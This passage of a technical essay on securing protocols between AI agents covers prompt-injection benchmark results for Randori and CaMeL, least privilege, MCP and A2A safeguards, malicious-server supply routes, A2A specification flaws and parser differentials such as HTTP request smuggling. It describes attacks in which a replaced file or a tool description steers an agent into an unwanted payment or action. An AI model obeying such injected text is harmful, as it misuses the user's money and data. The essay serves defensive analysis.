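Garby and colleagues tested Randori on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. There were 16 tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising recent transactions, and nine attacks. They ran each of the 144 combinations three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 runs under attack. They also ran CaMeL with two of the models, although some of those runs did not finish:

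| System | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, no policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
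| CaMeL, no policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, with policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The policy checks roughly halved the number of tasks that CaMeL completed. TypeGuard, a similar system, had the same problem with AgentDojo's workplace messaging tasks, completing 15 of 21 without its policies and only 8 with them. Randori did much better with its checks on, but it uses only some of CaMeL's policies, and with 16 tasks the margins of error are around 20 percentage points.

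The low attack rates are weaker evidence for the value of labels than they seem, because the attacks in AgentDojo rarely tested the labels. Most of the measured protection came from separating the planner from the untrusted text. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed an action that the user's task would never include, so this separation was usually enough. Even in the other 47, CaMeL without its policy checks resisted every attack with GPT-5.2 and all but three with MiMo-v2.5.

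The few attacks that succeeded are more informative about learned protocols. Randori failed twice, both times on the same combination of task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The plan endorsed the file's contents, so the payment tool accepted them. When Garby and colleagues removed the endorsement, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer do the user's task either.

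When CaMeL ran without policy checks, two of its failures were in a task that required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could call any tool named in the file, so the file's contents could control the agent's actions even though the planner had never read them. Adopting a protocol is a similar task because the agent has to follow instructions in a stranger's document. The agent's plan should take the message format from that document, but never the choice of which tools to call.

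Running a second model also costs money. *SPIDES* (2026) applies similar tracking to agents that use web browsers, and estimates a cost of $0.37 to $1.42 per task, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without it. An agent that adopts a protocol needs the quarantined model mainly to read the specification, so the extra cost matters most for protocols the agent rarely uses.

### Harm within the permitted actions

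The main objection to confinement is that an attacker can do harm without breaking any rule, but this objection also applies to strict grammars. Bob can still send a false forecast through a perfectly contained routine. Displaying a value also carries some risk, because the owner might see the attacker's account number and use it. In Randori's two failures, the user had asked for the kind of payment that the attacker wanted.

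Defenders of confinement reply that owners should permit less, so that a hostile peer has less to misuse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege for agents into five levels. Bob's owner could apply them to the weather routine like this:

| Level | Possible limit |
|---|---|
| Available tools | The forecast lookup and nothing else |
| Individual calls | One lookup for each valid request |
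| Inputs | A place on Bob's list and a date in the next two weeks |
| Data returned | Three weather fields, with no customer records |
| Delegation | No passing the lookup function to other agents |

These limits prevent a hostile specification from turning a weather service into a way to read Bob's customer records, but they can't ensure that its forecasts are correct.

People tend to grant far more access than a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one company's analysis in which accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and another in which 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed. Agents don't necessarily choose better. In a test with 544 scenarios, six of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 per cent of the time.

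A system could estimate permissions from a description of the task, but the estimate may be too narrow or too broad, and a manipulated prompt could lead the system to grant too much. This risk is greater if the specification lists the access that the protocol needs, because the sender would then influence the limits on its own code. The receiver should set the permissions from its owner's request before any model reads the specification, much as CaMeL writes its plan first. If the protocol needs more access, the owner can decide whether to allow it.

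Least privilege is also hard to evaluate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed criteria, and recommends measuring how many attacks a system stops, how often it blocks legitimate actions, and how much work it creates for users. By these measures, a system that asks the owner to approve every message would be a poor solution, even if no attack succeeded.

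When the task is to pay a stranger, the owner can't remove the dangerous permission to pay but can limit the amount. If Alice may pay each new peer no more than €20, one dishonest peer can take at most €20. But an agent on an open network could deal with 500 peers, some of them run by the same attacker under different names, and lose €10,000 without exceeding that limit. The owner therefore also needs to limit the total.

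## The case for protocols published and signed in advance

Confinement limits the harm a hostile specification can do once an agent has accepted it. An agent could instead refuse to learn protocols from strangers and use a few public ones, such as MCP and A2A, through code that programmers have written and reviewed. To sell forecasts to Alice, Bob would have to support one of these protocols, and Alice would never write code from Bob's text.

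In *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, Rosenberg and Jennings (2025) argue for common standards at the IETF. They suggest that agent protocols could become the next layer of the internet, above application protocols such as HTTP, which carries web pages. They want designers to consider security and privacy in depth before the protocols are widely adopted, because so much could depend on them.

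The industry has moved some way in this direction. Developers download MCP's main software libraries nearly half a billion times a month, according to the July release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). More than 150 organisations support A2A, and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into it in August 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

### What an MCP server still supplies

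In MCP, a server offers tools and a client in the agent's software calls them. Suppose Bob runs an MCP server with a tool like the ones in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification. Alice would get a forecast in four steps:

1. *List.* Alice's client asks Bob's server which tools it has.

2. *Describe.* The server returns a tool called "get_weather_data", with a description in English and two schemas. A schema is a set of rules for the fields in a message. The input here must contain a location, and the output must contain a temperature, the conditions and the humidity.

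3. *Choose.* Alice's model reads the description and decides whether to call the tool.

4. *Call.* The client sends the location. The server returns a result, which the client can check against the output schema.

MCP's only mandatory components are the base protocol, versioning and the message patterns (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a server doesn't have to offer tools. If it does, MCP fixes how a client lists and calls them and how the server reports errors. Bob still supplies the tool's name, its description and a schema with the rules for its fields, which made up much of the weather document in Agora. The main difference is that in MCP an existing library reads the schema, so Alice's model doesn't have to write a parser.

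Alice's model still reads Bob's description, which could contain a prompt injection. The specification also recommends passing a tool's error messages to the model so it can correct its request, and Bob writes those too. Bob can change the list of tools at any time. The specification recommends that a server notify clients that have subscribed to such changes, but doesn't require it.

The July version also now lets servers use any keyword from the 2020 edition of JSON Schema, a standard language for writing schemas (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The same change limits the resources that some keywords can consume and sets rules for schemas that refer to other schemas. LangSec researchers would probably have preferred a smaller language.

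A shared protocol also makes it easy to combine tools from different servers. One server might read private files, another fetch web pages, and a third send messages. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged that the risk therefore depends on the whole session and can't be judged one server at a time.

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) measured this effect with the 2024 version of MCP and three models that are now old, including GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 47.8 per cent of the time when the only server was malicious, and 78.3 per cent of the time when one of five servers was. Blocking all data flows between servers cut the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3 to 8.7 per cent, but it also cut the share of tasks that agents completed from 94.2 to 61.8 per cent. When the user had to approve each flow instead, 31.7 per cent of these attacks succeeded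 and agents completed 87.4 per cent of their tasks.

### Which protections are mandatory

MCP's current rules on tools divide the work of security unevenly:

| Protection | Who applies it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs | Server | Mandatory |
| Return results that match the output schema, if there is one | Server | Mandatory |
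| Distrust a tool's annotations unless the server is trusted | Client | Mandatory |
| Check results before passing them to the model | Client | Recommended |
| Show inputs to the user before sending them | Client | Recommended |
| Let a person refuse a tool call | Agent's application | Recommended |

Annotations are optional properties that describe how a tool behaves. IntuitionLabs points out that authorisation, which determines what a client may access on a server, is also optional.

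The server is responsible for most of the mandatory protections. They protect an honest server from a hostile client, but a client can't rely on a hostile server to implement them. Most of the measures that would protect a client from a hostile server are only recommended, so a client can omit them and still comply.

The general overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) says that the agent's application "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But this "must" is in lower case, and the same document gives such words their binding meaning only in capitals. It also states that MCP can't enforce its security principles at the protocol level.

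### Agent cards and signatures

A2A connects agents to other agents, so the other side is closer to the unknown peer in Agora. A client starts by downloading an agent card, a JSON file that lists the other agent's name, skills, address and login requirements. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that skills consist only of names, tags and examples, with no formal meaning. A language model or the client's own rules must still decide which agent suits a task.

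The card is untrusted text from the network, and it determines where the client sends its work. An impostor could copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address. A2A's defence is a digital signature, which works as follows:

1. The publisher puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces.

2. The publisher signs this text with a private key and adds the signature to the card.

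3. The client puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed the address, the check fails.

4. The client decides whether it trusts the organisation that owns the key.

According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, publishers may sign their cards, and clients should verify any signature they find. Neither is mandatory. In the agent framework AG2, developers have to install an extra package and then turn on both signing and verification. Unlike the protection of an encrypted connection, a signature stays with the card, so a client can still check a copy that came from a registry.

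Ghumare recommends client-side verification above every other security measure, because "an unverified card is a URL a stranger chose for you". The fourth step is still necessary because a card can include the address of the public key, and an impostor who wrote the card could also supply the key. Agora's hash check has the same weakness. A client needs a list of trusted keys from a source other than the card.

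### Pinning and registries

A receiver can also pin a specification by recording the hash of a reviewed version and accepting only that version. The receiver's owner or a trusted reviewer supplies the hash, rather than the sender as in Agora, so a hostile peer cannot substitute a different text.

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* does something similar for tools. It compares each tool's schema with a saved baseline and rates how serious any change is. Its components fail closed, so they block an operation if a check goes wrong. Two servers can both offer a tool called "search", so a pin should also identify the server. It should use something more reliable than the server's name, because MCP doesn't guarantee that those names are unique.

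Pinning a tool's definition doesn't pin the code behind it. Bob could leave the description and schemas of "get_weather_data" unchanged but start recording every customer's location. Agora suits pinning better in one respect, because Alice runs its own routine. Alice's owner could approve the hash of the document and the routine, and forbid all others. Alice would keep the savings from using a routine but couldn't adopt a new protocol without approval.

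Owners who don't want to review every document themselves could rely on a registry. A2A has no standard registry, so each organisation has to choose or build one. A registry's value depends on what its operator checks and whether users get the software from it.

Maloyan and Namiot examined 127 guides to installing MCP servers and identified four ways that a malicious server could reach users:

| Route | Share |
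|---|---|
| A package with nearly the same name as a trusted one | 34% |
| A compromised component in a popular server | 28% |
| A tutorial that links to a malicious copy | 23% |
| A marketplace with little vetting | 15% |

They also found that 73 per cent of the guides told users to run code directly from GitHub without verifying its integrity. These figures count openings for attackers, not known malicious servers, so they don't show how often registries contain bad entries. They do show why a listing is a weak check, since a package can be listed under a misleading name, and a genuine package can become dangerous after a reviewer has approved it.

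Maloyan and Namiot propose that an authority issue each server a signed certificate listing what the server may do, such as provide tools or read-only data. Companies that make agent software would run these authorities and recognise each other's certificates. Combining the certificates with message signatures and limits on flows between servers reduced the overall success rate of attacks from 52.8 to 12.4 per cent in the same tests with older models. But a certificate doesn't show that a permitted tool returns honest results.

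### A fixed vocabulary at the IETF

Standards bodies could also publish the contents of messages in advance. Mackay (2026), in *Agent Action Compression Protocol (AACP) Version 1.4*, proposes a vocabulary of 12 actions, such as "FETCH" and "REPORT", and seven areas of business, such as "HR" and "LEGAL". A request for March's salary records might begin like this:

`FETCH|HR|return:HR-Agent|aacp:1.1|res:emp_salary|period:2026-03`

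A public registry holds 241 ready-made messages of this kind. Mackay added the format to four agent frameworks and ran five office workflows with 59 messages between agents. Writing those messages had taken 59 calls to a language model, and with the format it took none. The total cost fell by 18 to 85 per cent, depending on the framework. Agents can therefore get some of Agora's savings without learning a protocol from a peer, as long as somebody has foreseen the task.

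The draft also shows that publishing a specification doesn't make it a reviewed standard. Mackay submitted the draft as an individual, and it expires on 19 December 2026. One passage forbids software to reject a message with an unknown action, but another requires validators to check that the action is recognised, so a programmer could reasonably build either a strict or a tolerant receiver. Most of the draft's protection against prompt injection is a recommendation to sanitise fields before a model reads them.

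### Ahoy's middle course

The main drawback of fixed protocols is that they can't cover everything agents might need to do. Rosenberg and Jennings themselves describe a travel agent that has no advance knowledge of an airline's booking service and has to learn how it works. *Ahoy*, by Joshi, Singh and Chopra, also criticises A2A for reducing all communication to one agent delegating a task to another. A buyer and a seller are independent parties who need to be able to make and refuse offers.

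Ahoy lets a language-model agent use many different protocols without writing code for any of them. People write the protocols beforehand in BSPL, a formal language that specifies what an agent must know before it can send each message. These are the first five messages in a protocol for buying goods:

| Message | From | To | Sender must already know | New information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a quote | Buyer | Seller | Nothing | Order number, item |
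| Quote | Seller | Buyer | Order number, item | Price |
| Accept | Buyer | Seller | Order number, item, price | Address, response |
| Reject | Buyer | Seller | Order number, item, price | Outcome, response |
| Ship | Seller | Shipper | Order number, item, address | Shipped |

The table determines which sequences of events are possible. The seller can't arrange shipping before the buyer accepts, because the seller learns the address only from the acceptance. The buyer can't both accept and reject the same quote, because both messages set "response" and each value can be set only once per order. Tools can check a protocol like this for errors before any agent adopts it.

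While the protocol runs, an ordinary program called an adapter works out which messages the agent may send next. The language model chooses one and fills in the new information, and the adapter checks the message before sending it. The model decides whether a price is reasonable, but it can't invent a new kind of message or skip a step.

Joshi and colleagues tested Ahoy with Claude Haiku 4.5. As a buyer, the agent received quotes of $5 and $4 for a pen and accepted the cheaper one, using four model calls in 20 seconds. It also took part in a purchase protocol and a logistics protocol at the same time, sending 20 messages without mixing up the orders. When a user wanted delivery as soon as possible, it chose the express option.

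The adapter never had to reject a message in these tests. This suggests the model was competent, but it also means the tests, which included no hostile peers, didn't show how well the adapter stops a model that a peer has manipulated. A formal protocol can still carry free text in a field such as "item". Ahoy also calls a model for its decisions, so it gives up most of the savings from routines.

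Users can load new protocols into Ahoy, so it still matters who wrote them. Each protocol includes English comments that explain its messages, and Ahoy puts these comments in the model's main instructions, a particularly sensitive place for text from a stranger. A checker for the formal rules wouldn't detect a harmful comment, so a person should review the comments or remove them.

### Eleven weaknesses in A2A

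Public protocols can also have flaws in their design. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, searched version 1.0 of A2A for weaknesses that remain even if everyone follows the specification. They assumed that all parties obey every mandatory and recommended rule and turn on every optional safeguard, including signed cards. Their method works as follows:

1. *Extract the rules.* A language model reads the specification once for definitions and once for rules about behaviour. After checks against the original text, this produced 929 formal statements.

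2. *Build a model of the protocol.* The model consists of states, such as a task being in progress, and transitions between them, such as the task finishing. Only 283 of the statements described states or transitions. Once the researchers had removed duplicates, 37 states and 76 transitions remained.

3. *Look for gaps.* A language model searches for problems such as a sensitive transition that requires no permission.

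4. *Try to refute each finding.* The attack must follow a possible path through the model, and no rule in the specification may prevent it. Three of the researchers then review the findings that survive.

Five searches produced 17 candidates. The automated check rejected one, and the researchers rejected four as false alarms and one as a duplicate, which left 11. For comparison, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the intermediate model. It proposed nine attacks, all of which were impossible under the existing rules.

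Lotfi and colleagues report an F1 score of 84.6 per cent, a measure that combines the share of findings that are correct with the share of real weaknesses found. That score is possible only if the method missed no real weaknesses, but they could check this only among their own candidates, so A2A may have others. The 11 weaknesses they found are gaps in the specification, not successful attacks on working products, and a careful developer may already have closed some.

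One of the two most serious findings is that the A2A specification has no rule about who owns a "context", a group of related tasks that lets an agent remember what a client said earlier. The specification restricts who can access a task, but a second client that knows a context's identifier could join the conversation, receive answers based on the first client's information and influence later answers. The proposed fix is to link each context to the client that created it and reject any other client unless the owner has given permission.

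The other concerns chains of agents. If Alice passes a task to Bob and Bob passes it to Carol, Carol knows only that it came from Bob. When Carol needs permission to use an account, the request goes back along the chain with no record of who made it, so Alice's owner can't tell which agent is asking for access. An agent in the middle could also keep credentials that pass through it. Lotfi and colleagues propose attaching a signed record of the whole chain to the request and issuing credentials that work only for the intended agent.

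They tested both repairs, and a third for false claims about an agent's skills, using programs that search a formal model for violations. Each model allowed a violation under A2A's existing protections, and the proposed repair removed it.

### One repair for everyone

These findings weaken the claim that a published protocol is safe because experts designed it. Every program that follows the specification can inherit its flaws, so a single flaw may affect far more agents than one in a protocol that only Alice and Bob use.

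Supporters of public standards can reply that people found these flaws because the standard was public, and that its maintainers can repair it once for everyone. One run of the analysis cost $40.97 in model fees, and each finding took a person about 15 minutes or less to verify. The fees are tiny for A2A, but at Agora's 2024 prices, Alice and Bob would have to exchange about 2,050 forecasts to save that much. Analysing their short document would cost much less, but someone would have to repeat the work for every new protocol.

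MCP's July release shows how a shared repair can work. It requires clients to check which server issued a login code, which fixes a flaw that could lead a client to confuse one login server with another. Libraries for four programming languages supported the new version the day it was released. A2A has been slower. According to Ghumare, its JavaScript library reached version 1.0 four months after the specification was final. Lotfi and colleagues reported their two most serious findings to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on repairs.

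### Who can withdraw a bad specification

A repair protects agents only if they stop using the old version. The time this takes depends on who has the authority to withdraw it:

| What needs to be withdrawn | Who can withdraw it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of MCP | The maintainers | At least 12 months after they deprecate it |
| A name in A2A's specification | The maintainers | Normally at the next major version or later |
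| A tool on an MCP server | The server's operator | When clients next refresh their lists |
| A certificate in Maloyan and Namiot's proposal | The authority that issued it | Within 4 hours in an emergency, otherwise 24 |
| An Agora document or CBCL dialect | Each agent, for itself | Immediately for that agent, perhaps never for others |

MCP and A2A allow long periods for planned changes because developers need time to update their products. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends keeping an old name at least until the next major version after its replacement appears. That wait is sensible for a harmless name but too long for a dangerous feature.

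MCP's "sampling" feature, for example, lets a server send prompts to the client's model. Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks using it succeeded 67.2 per cent of the time. MCP's maintainers deprecated sampling in July 2026, but it will keep working until at least July 2027, though individual developers can turn it off sooner.

Approval can be withdrawn much faster with certificates because the authority can revoke one server's certificate without changing the protocol. This matters in Maloyan and Namiot's proposal because their example certificate is valid for 365 days. However, the four-hour limit is an untested target, and clients would refresh their information only once an hour. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that meeting such targets would burden a community that depends on volunteers. A single central authority would make withdrawal simpler, but if it failed or an attacker took it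 over, every agent that relied on it would be affected.

Without an authority, a bad specification can spread faster than any warning. CBCL dialects, for example, can spread quickly from agent to agent, and nobody can recall them. Deleting an Agora document from one database doesn't remove the copies in others, or the routines that agents have already written. Agents can distribute a corrected protocol just as quickly, and DelftClaw is designed for this. But each agent has to decide whether to accept the correction, and a hostile peer could send a false one.

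A list of approved hashes would allow faster withdrawal without changing the protocol. If a trusted publisher signed the list and agents refreshed it every hour, those agents would stop using a document within about an hour after its hash was removed. The publisher would need a policy for agents that can't reach the list. An attacker who blocks the connection can keep a bad protocol in use if those agents carry on, or shut them down if they are told to stop.

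## Do two readers of one specification agree?

A list of approved hashes can ensure that Alice and Bob use the same protocol document, but not that they interpret it the same way. Suppose a weather specification has a "date" field but doesn't specify its format. Alice asks for the forecast for 03/04, meaning 3 April. Bob's routine reads the month first and returns the forecast for 4 March. Both messages comply with the specification, so neither agent reports an error, and Alice passes the wrong day's forecast to its customers.

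Bob would misread 132 of the 365 dates in a year without any sign of trouble. On another 221, the day is above 12 and can't be a month, so his routine should reject the request. On the remaining 12, such as 5 May, the day and month are the same number, so both readings agree. A test vector with the date 25/12 would settle the order, but one with 05/05 would let both readings pass.

Security researchers call it a parser differential when two programs interpret the same input differently. A deterministic grammar of the kind LangSec recommends prevents some differentials by giving each message only one structure. It wouldn't help here because both agents find the same structure (two digits, a slash and two more digits) and disagree only about what the digits mean.

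### Names on a certificate

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs evidence that the site belongs to the bank. That evidence is a certificate, a signed document that links a website's name to a cryptographic key. The site's owner requests one from a certificate authority, a company that checks that the owner controls the name and then signs the certificate. The browser checks the signature and compares the name with the address the user wanted.

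The system works only if the authority and the browser read the same name. Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson (2009), in *PKI Layer Cake*, showed that they might not. One certificate could contain several names of the same type, and common software handled them differently:

| Software | Names it used |
|---|---|
| OpenSSL | The first |
| Internet Explorer's library | All of them |
| Firefox's library | The last |

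A certificate authority that relied on OpenSSL could check one name and sign a certificate that a browser then accepted for a different name. The owner of an ordinary website could have used such a certificate to impersonate a bank.

Any of these three rules would have worked if everyone had used it. Some other cases in the paper were ordinary bugs. For example, Internet Explorer's library misread certain oversized field numbers and so recognised a name where other programs found an unknown field.

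The repair was awkward because the problem was, as Kaminsky and colleagues put it, "unfortunately smeared across" browser makers, library developers and certificate authorities. They wanted the libraries to change, and thought browser makers and authorities might also have to agree on a policy and find out how exposed they were. A newer field for names was less worrying because its designers had meant it to hold several names. Even there, they could only "expect or at least hope" that all parsers would use every name.

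### Where one web request ends

Many websites have a front-end server that collects requests from different users and passes them to a back-end server over a shared connection. Both servers have to work out where each request ends. HTTP/1.1, a version of the web's main protocol, has two ways to indicate this. The sender can state the total length in bytes, or it can send the content in chunks, each with its own size, and finish with a chunk of size zero.

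Some early programs sent chunks but also included an estimated total so that the other side could display a progress bar. According to the IETF's 2022 standard for HTTP/1.1, this is why the chunk sizes override the total rather than being incompatible with it. Servers that support only HTTP/1.0 generally don't support chunks. If a request contains both a total and chunks, the front end and the back end may therefore place its end at different points. The back end then treats the leftover bytes as the start of the next request, which may be another user's.

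This is called HTTP request smuggling. Segal (2005) announced the first paper on it in *A new whitepaper by Watchfire* and listed the possible consequences, including hijacked sessions, false pages in a site's cache and requests that passed through a firewall undetected. Klein (2020) recalls in *HTTP Request Smuggling In 2020* that Linhart, Klein, Heled and Orrin wrote the paper and that little work followed for years.

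The IETF's HTTP standard now forbids senders to give a request's length both as a total and chunk by chunk. A server that forwards a request with both must first remove the total. A server that receives one may reject it or use the chunk lengths alone, but either way it must then close the connection so that leftover bytes can't become part of another request.

While the IETF's working group was revising the standard, Nottingham (2021) told the group in a message that researchers had found a combination of servers that was vulnerable "even if the specification's requirements are followed closely". He asked whether to make the draft's advice stricter. It said that a request with both lengths "ought to be handled as an error", and the published version still has the word "ought".

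Compliant programs can also differ in which line endings they accept. A line in HTTP/1.1 ends with two characters, but a receiver may accept the second one alone, so one receiver can accept a line ending that another refuses. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2023) records a proposal to extend this permission to the lines that contain chunk sizes, but the IETF rejected it.

Engineers disagree about whether HTTP/1.1 is worth repairing. *HTTP/1 Must Die*, by the web security toolmaker PortSwigger, argues that six years of patches have failed and that sites should use HTTP/2 between their front-end and back-end servers. HTTP/2 leaves very little ambiguity about a message's length, but some large vendors did not yet support it on that connection. In *What about http 1 must die?*, a reply on the Squid proxy server's mailing list, Jeffries (2025) objects that programs avoid several of the reported problems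 if they properly implement the standard's security requirements. He is probably right about those, but Nottingham's example suggests that better compliance won't remove all the problems.

The latest evidence supports PortSwigger's view. PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) describes an AI system that James Kettle, the company's research director, built to look for problems of this type. It read 138 technical specifications, generated 30,000 ideas and tested them on sites whose owners had invited such testing. It confirmed about 700 vulnerable systems, including some at banks and governments. Kettle published the results in August (Hughes, *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, 2026), 21 years after the first paper. A protocol that two agents negotiate in a few messages has had far less review than HTTP, and people can now search any specification for disagreements cheaply.

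### Two parsers in one database

The two readers can also be parts of the same product, such as CouchDB, a database that stores records as JSON. The JSON standard recommends that the names in an object be unique but has no binding rule for repeated names, so some parsers keep the first copy, some keep the last and others reject the record.

Apache CouchDB's security advisory *CVE-2017-12635* (2017) describes two parsers, one written in Erlang and the other in JavaScript, that handled repeated field names differently. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2017-12635*, when a new user's record contained two copies of the "roles" field, which sets a user's permissions, CouchDB used one copy to decide whether to accept the record and the other to authorize the user's later actions. Someone without administrator rights could thereby obtain them and, with the help of a second flaw, run commands on the server.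 The developers rated the problem critical and told all users to upgrade to version 1.7.1 or 2.1.1.

Security bugs with this cause are hard to count. *CVE-2017-12635* (2017), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classifies the CouchDB flaw as "improper privilege management". That accurately describes the result, but someone searching for parser problems by category would miss it.

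Alice and Bob's weather protocol also uses JSON and has no rule for a repeated field. Bob's routine should reject a request with two locations, even though the document doesn't require this.

### Why the pair can be unsafe

In the CouchDB case, a person reviewing either the JavaScript parser or the Erlang parser alone would have found that it kept one copy of a repeated name, as JSON allows. The danger came from using one parser for the check and the other for the steps that followed.

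Let *A(m)* be the checking program's reading of a message *m*, and *B(m)* the reading of the program that acts on it. The system tests whether *A(m)* is allowed, then does *B(m)*. If the two readings differ, even a perfect test can let through a forbidden action. The developers need to know that *B(m)* is allowed whenever *A(m)* is, which holds if the readings are equal for every message that passes the check. Testing *A* or *B* alone does not establish either condition.

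The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of parsers. Ten independently written parsers form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. Ordinary software has few enough parsers that developers can test the most important combinations. If every agent writes its own parser, nearly every new pair of agents will be untested.

Within one system, the remedy is to parse each message once and pass the parsed result, not the original bytes, to every later step. If CouchDB had done this with new users' records, the check and the later decisions would have used the same roles. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) reported that most pairs of parsers from agent software read some inputs differently, and that parsing each input once removed the problem.

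An agent can apply this rule to the messages it receives. For example, Bob's routine could parse a request once and pass only the place and date to the function that queries the database, so that the function never parses the original message.

The rule can't make Alice and Bob agree. They run on separate machines, so Bob has to parse the bytes that Alice sends. A certificate authority and a browser have the same problem, with months or years between the two readings. The best either pair can do is leave as little choice as possible. In CBCL, O'Connor uses a standard written form for messages to reduce the differences that the grammar leaves. A receiver could enforce such a form by parsing each message, writing it out again and rejecting it if the bytes don't match. This would catch a repeated field or an unusual line ending, but it would miss the ambiguity in Alice's 03/04, which would be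 written out unchanged.

### Ambiguous sentences in a 1981 standard

Most internet standards are written in English, which leaves more room for disagreement than JSON does. *Semi-Automated Protocol Disambiguation and Code Generation* (Yen, Lévai and colleagues, 2020) examines the standard for ICMP, a simple protocol from 1981 that the "ping" command uses to check whether another computer is reachable.

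One study examined ICMP programs that 39 graduate students had written from the standard and related documents. Linux could correctly read the ping replies of only 24. One program didn't compile, and the other 14 had mistakes such as replies of the wrong length. Five of the 14 got the checksum wrong. A checksum is a number calculated from a message so that the receiver can detect damage. The standard specifies where the part of the message to include starts, but not where it ends. The students interpreted this in seven ways, including the header alone, the header with the content, and a fixed number of bytes.

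Inexperience explains some of the errors, but professionals also have to choose an end point when they read that sentence. Engineers traditionally find such problems by reviewing drafts and testing their programs against each other. Yen and colleagues built a system called SAGE to find them in the text:

1. *Parse.* An older kind of language software, not a large language model, lists every meaning it can find for a sentence. The ambiguous sentences in the ICMP standard had between 2 and 46.

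2. *Narrow down.* SAGE removes impossible meanings, such as one that assigns a value to a number, and merges those that amount to the same thing.

3. *Rewrite.* If several meanings remain, or none, a person has to rewrite the sentence.

4. *Generate and test.* SAGE turns the remaining meanings into code. If the code fails a test, the text may be missing an instruction.

The standard contained 87 relevant sentences. Four still had more than one meaning after the second step, and SAGE couldn't find any meaning for a fifth. Six others produced code that failed its tests. All six were versions of the same sentence, which states that an identifier "may be zero" but not whether this applies to the sender, the receiver or both. Once people had rewritten these 11 sentences, SAGE's code worked with Linux's standard tools.

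That is about one sentence in eight, although the standard repeats itself and only four of the 11 were distinct. It is still a lot for a short, simple document that engineers had been using for nearly 40 years.

SAGE also had trouble with instructions that depended on other parts of a document. In the standard for NTP, which synchronises clocks, one rule joined two modes with "and" where the correct meaning was "or". A reader could tell this only from a different section, which SAGE couldn't take into account because it handled each sentence separately.

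SAGE found two ways to group the words in the checksum sentence and merged them because both described the same calculation. The sentence also lacked an end point for the sum, but that was not a problem of grammar. SAGE's code probably worked only because people had already programmed the sum.

Yen and colleagues doubted that anyone could ever fully automate the translation of standards into code. Language models have since become much better at it, and they can use context from a whole document, but they can't recover information that the text doesn't contain. A model can get the ICMP checksum right because its training data probably included many correct programs. If a peer has just invented a protocol, the model has no such examples and has to guess what the author meant.

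### 360 programs from four specifications

Emilov tested whether language models that read the same DelftClaw specification would write programs that behave alike. The first experiment used four fixed specifications, in increasing order of difficulty: echo, content, payment and file transfer. In file transfer, the hardest, the agent has to assemble a file from several parts and check it against a hash. Each protocol had a hand-written reference program.

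Emilov had three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) compile each specification ten times at each of three temperatures, for a total of 360 programs. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Newer Opus models were available, but they no longer let users change the temperature.

The programs then ran as agents on DelftClaw's network software. A script put them through a normal exchange, followed by awkward messages that tested the limits of what they could handle. Emilov measured agreement with the reference in two ways:

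- *Functional agreement* means that the program recorded the results the specification called for.

- *Stored-data agreement* means that everything the program stored was identical, byte for byte.

For instance, two payment routines might both record a payment of €20, while one also stores the time it arrived. They would agree functionally but store different data.

All 360 programs passed the tests in their specifications and had full functional agreement with the reference. The stored data varied much more. Each figure below covers 30 programs:

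| Protocol | Functional, every model | Stored data, Haiku 4.5 | Stored data, Sonnet 4.6 | Stored data, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Content | 100% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Payment | 100% | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| File transfer | 100% | 0% | 23% | 70% |

The differences in stored data don't affect the messages between agents. They would matter if agents copied records from each other, as they do with DelftClaw's shared membership log. Emilov attributes the differences to the documents, which specify the layout of messages but not of stored records. A stricter template might prevent the differences, though Emilov hasn't tested one.

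The functional result is impressive because the specifications described much of the behaviour only in prose. Temperature made no difference, and the smallest model did as well as the largest. Emilov scored only programs that had passed their specification's tests. This rule could have hidden failures, but every program passed, so it excluded none.

Many of the 360 programs were duplicates. Between 3 and 70 per cent of the pairs Emilov compared had different code, depending on the protocol and temperature. At the low end, 97 per cent of pairs were identical programs, so their agreement is little evidence of how different programs behave. Emilov's conclusion that the agreement came from similar behaviour and not from identical code is only partly true.

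Emilov also writes that the rates have no sampling error because they cover every program in the experiment. That is correct for those programs, but a receiver has to handle programs that were not in the experiment. When independent trials produce no failures, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible failure rate at three divided by the number of trials. That is about 0.8 per cent for all 360 trials and 10 per cent for the 30 trials of one model with one protocol.

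### When models write the specifications

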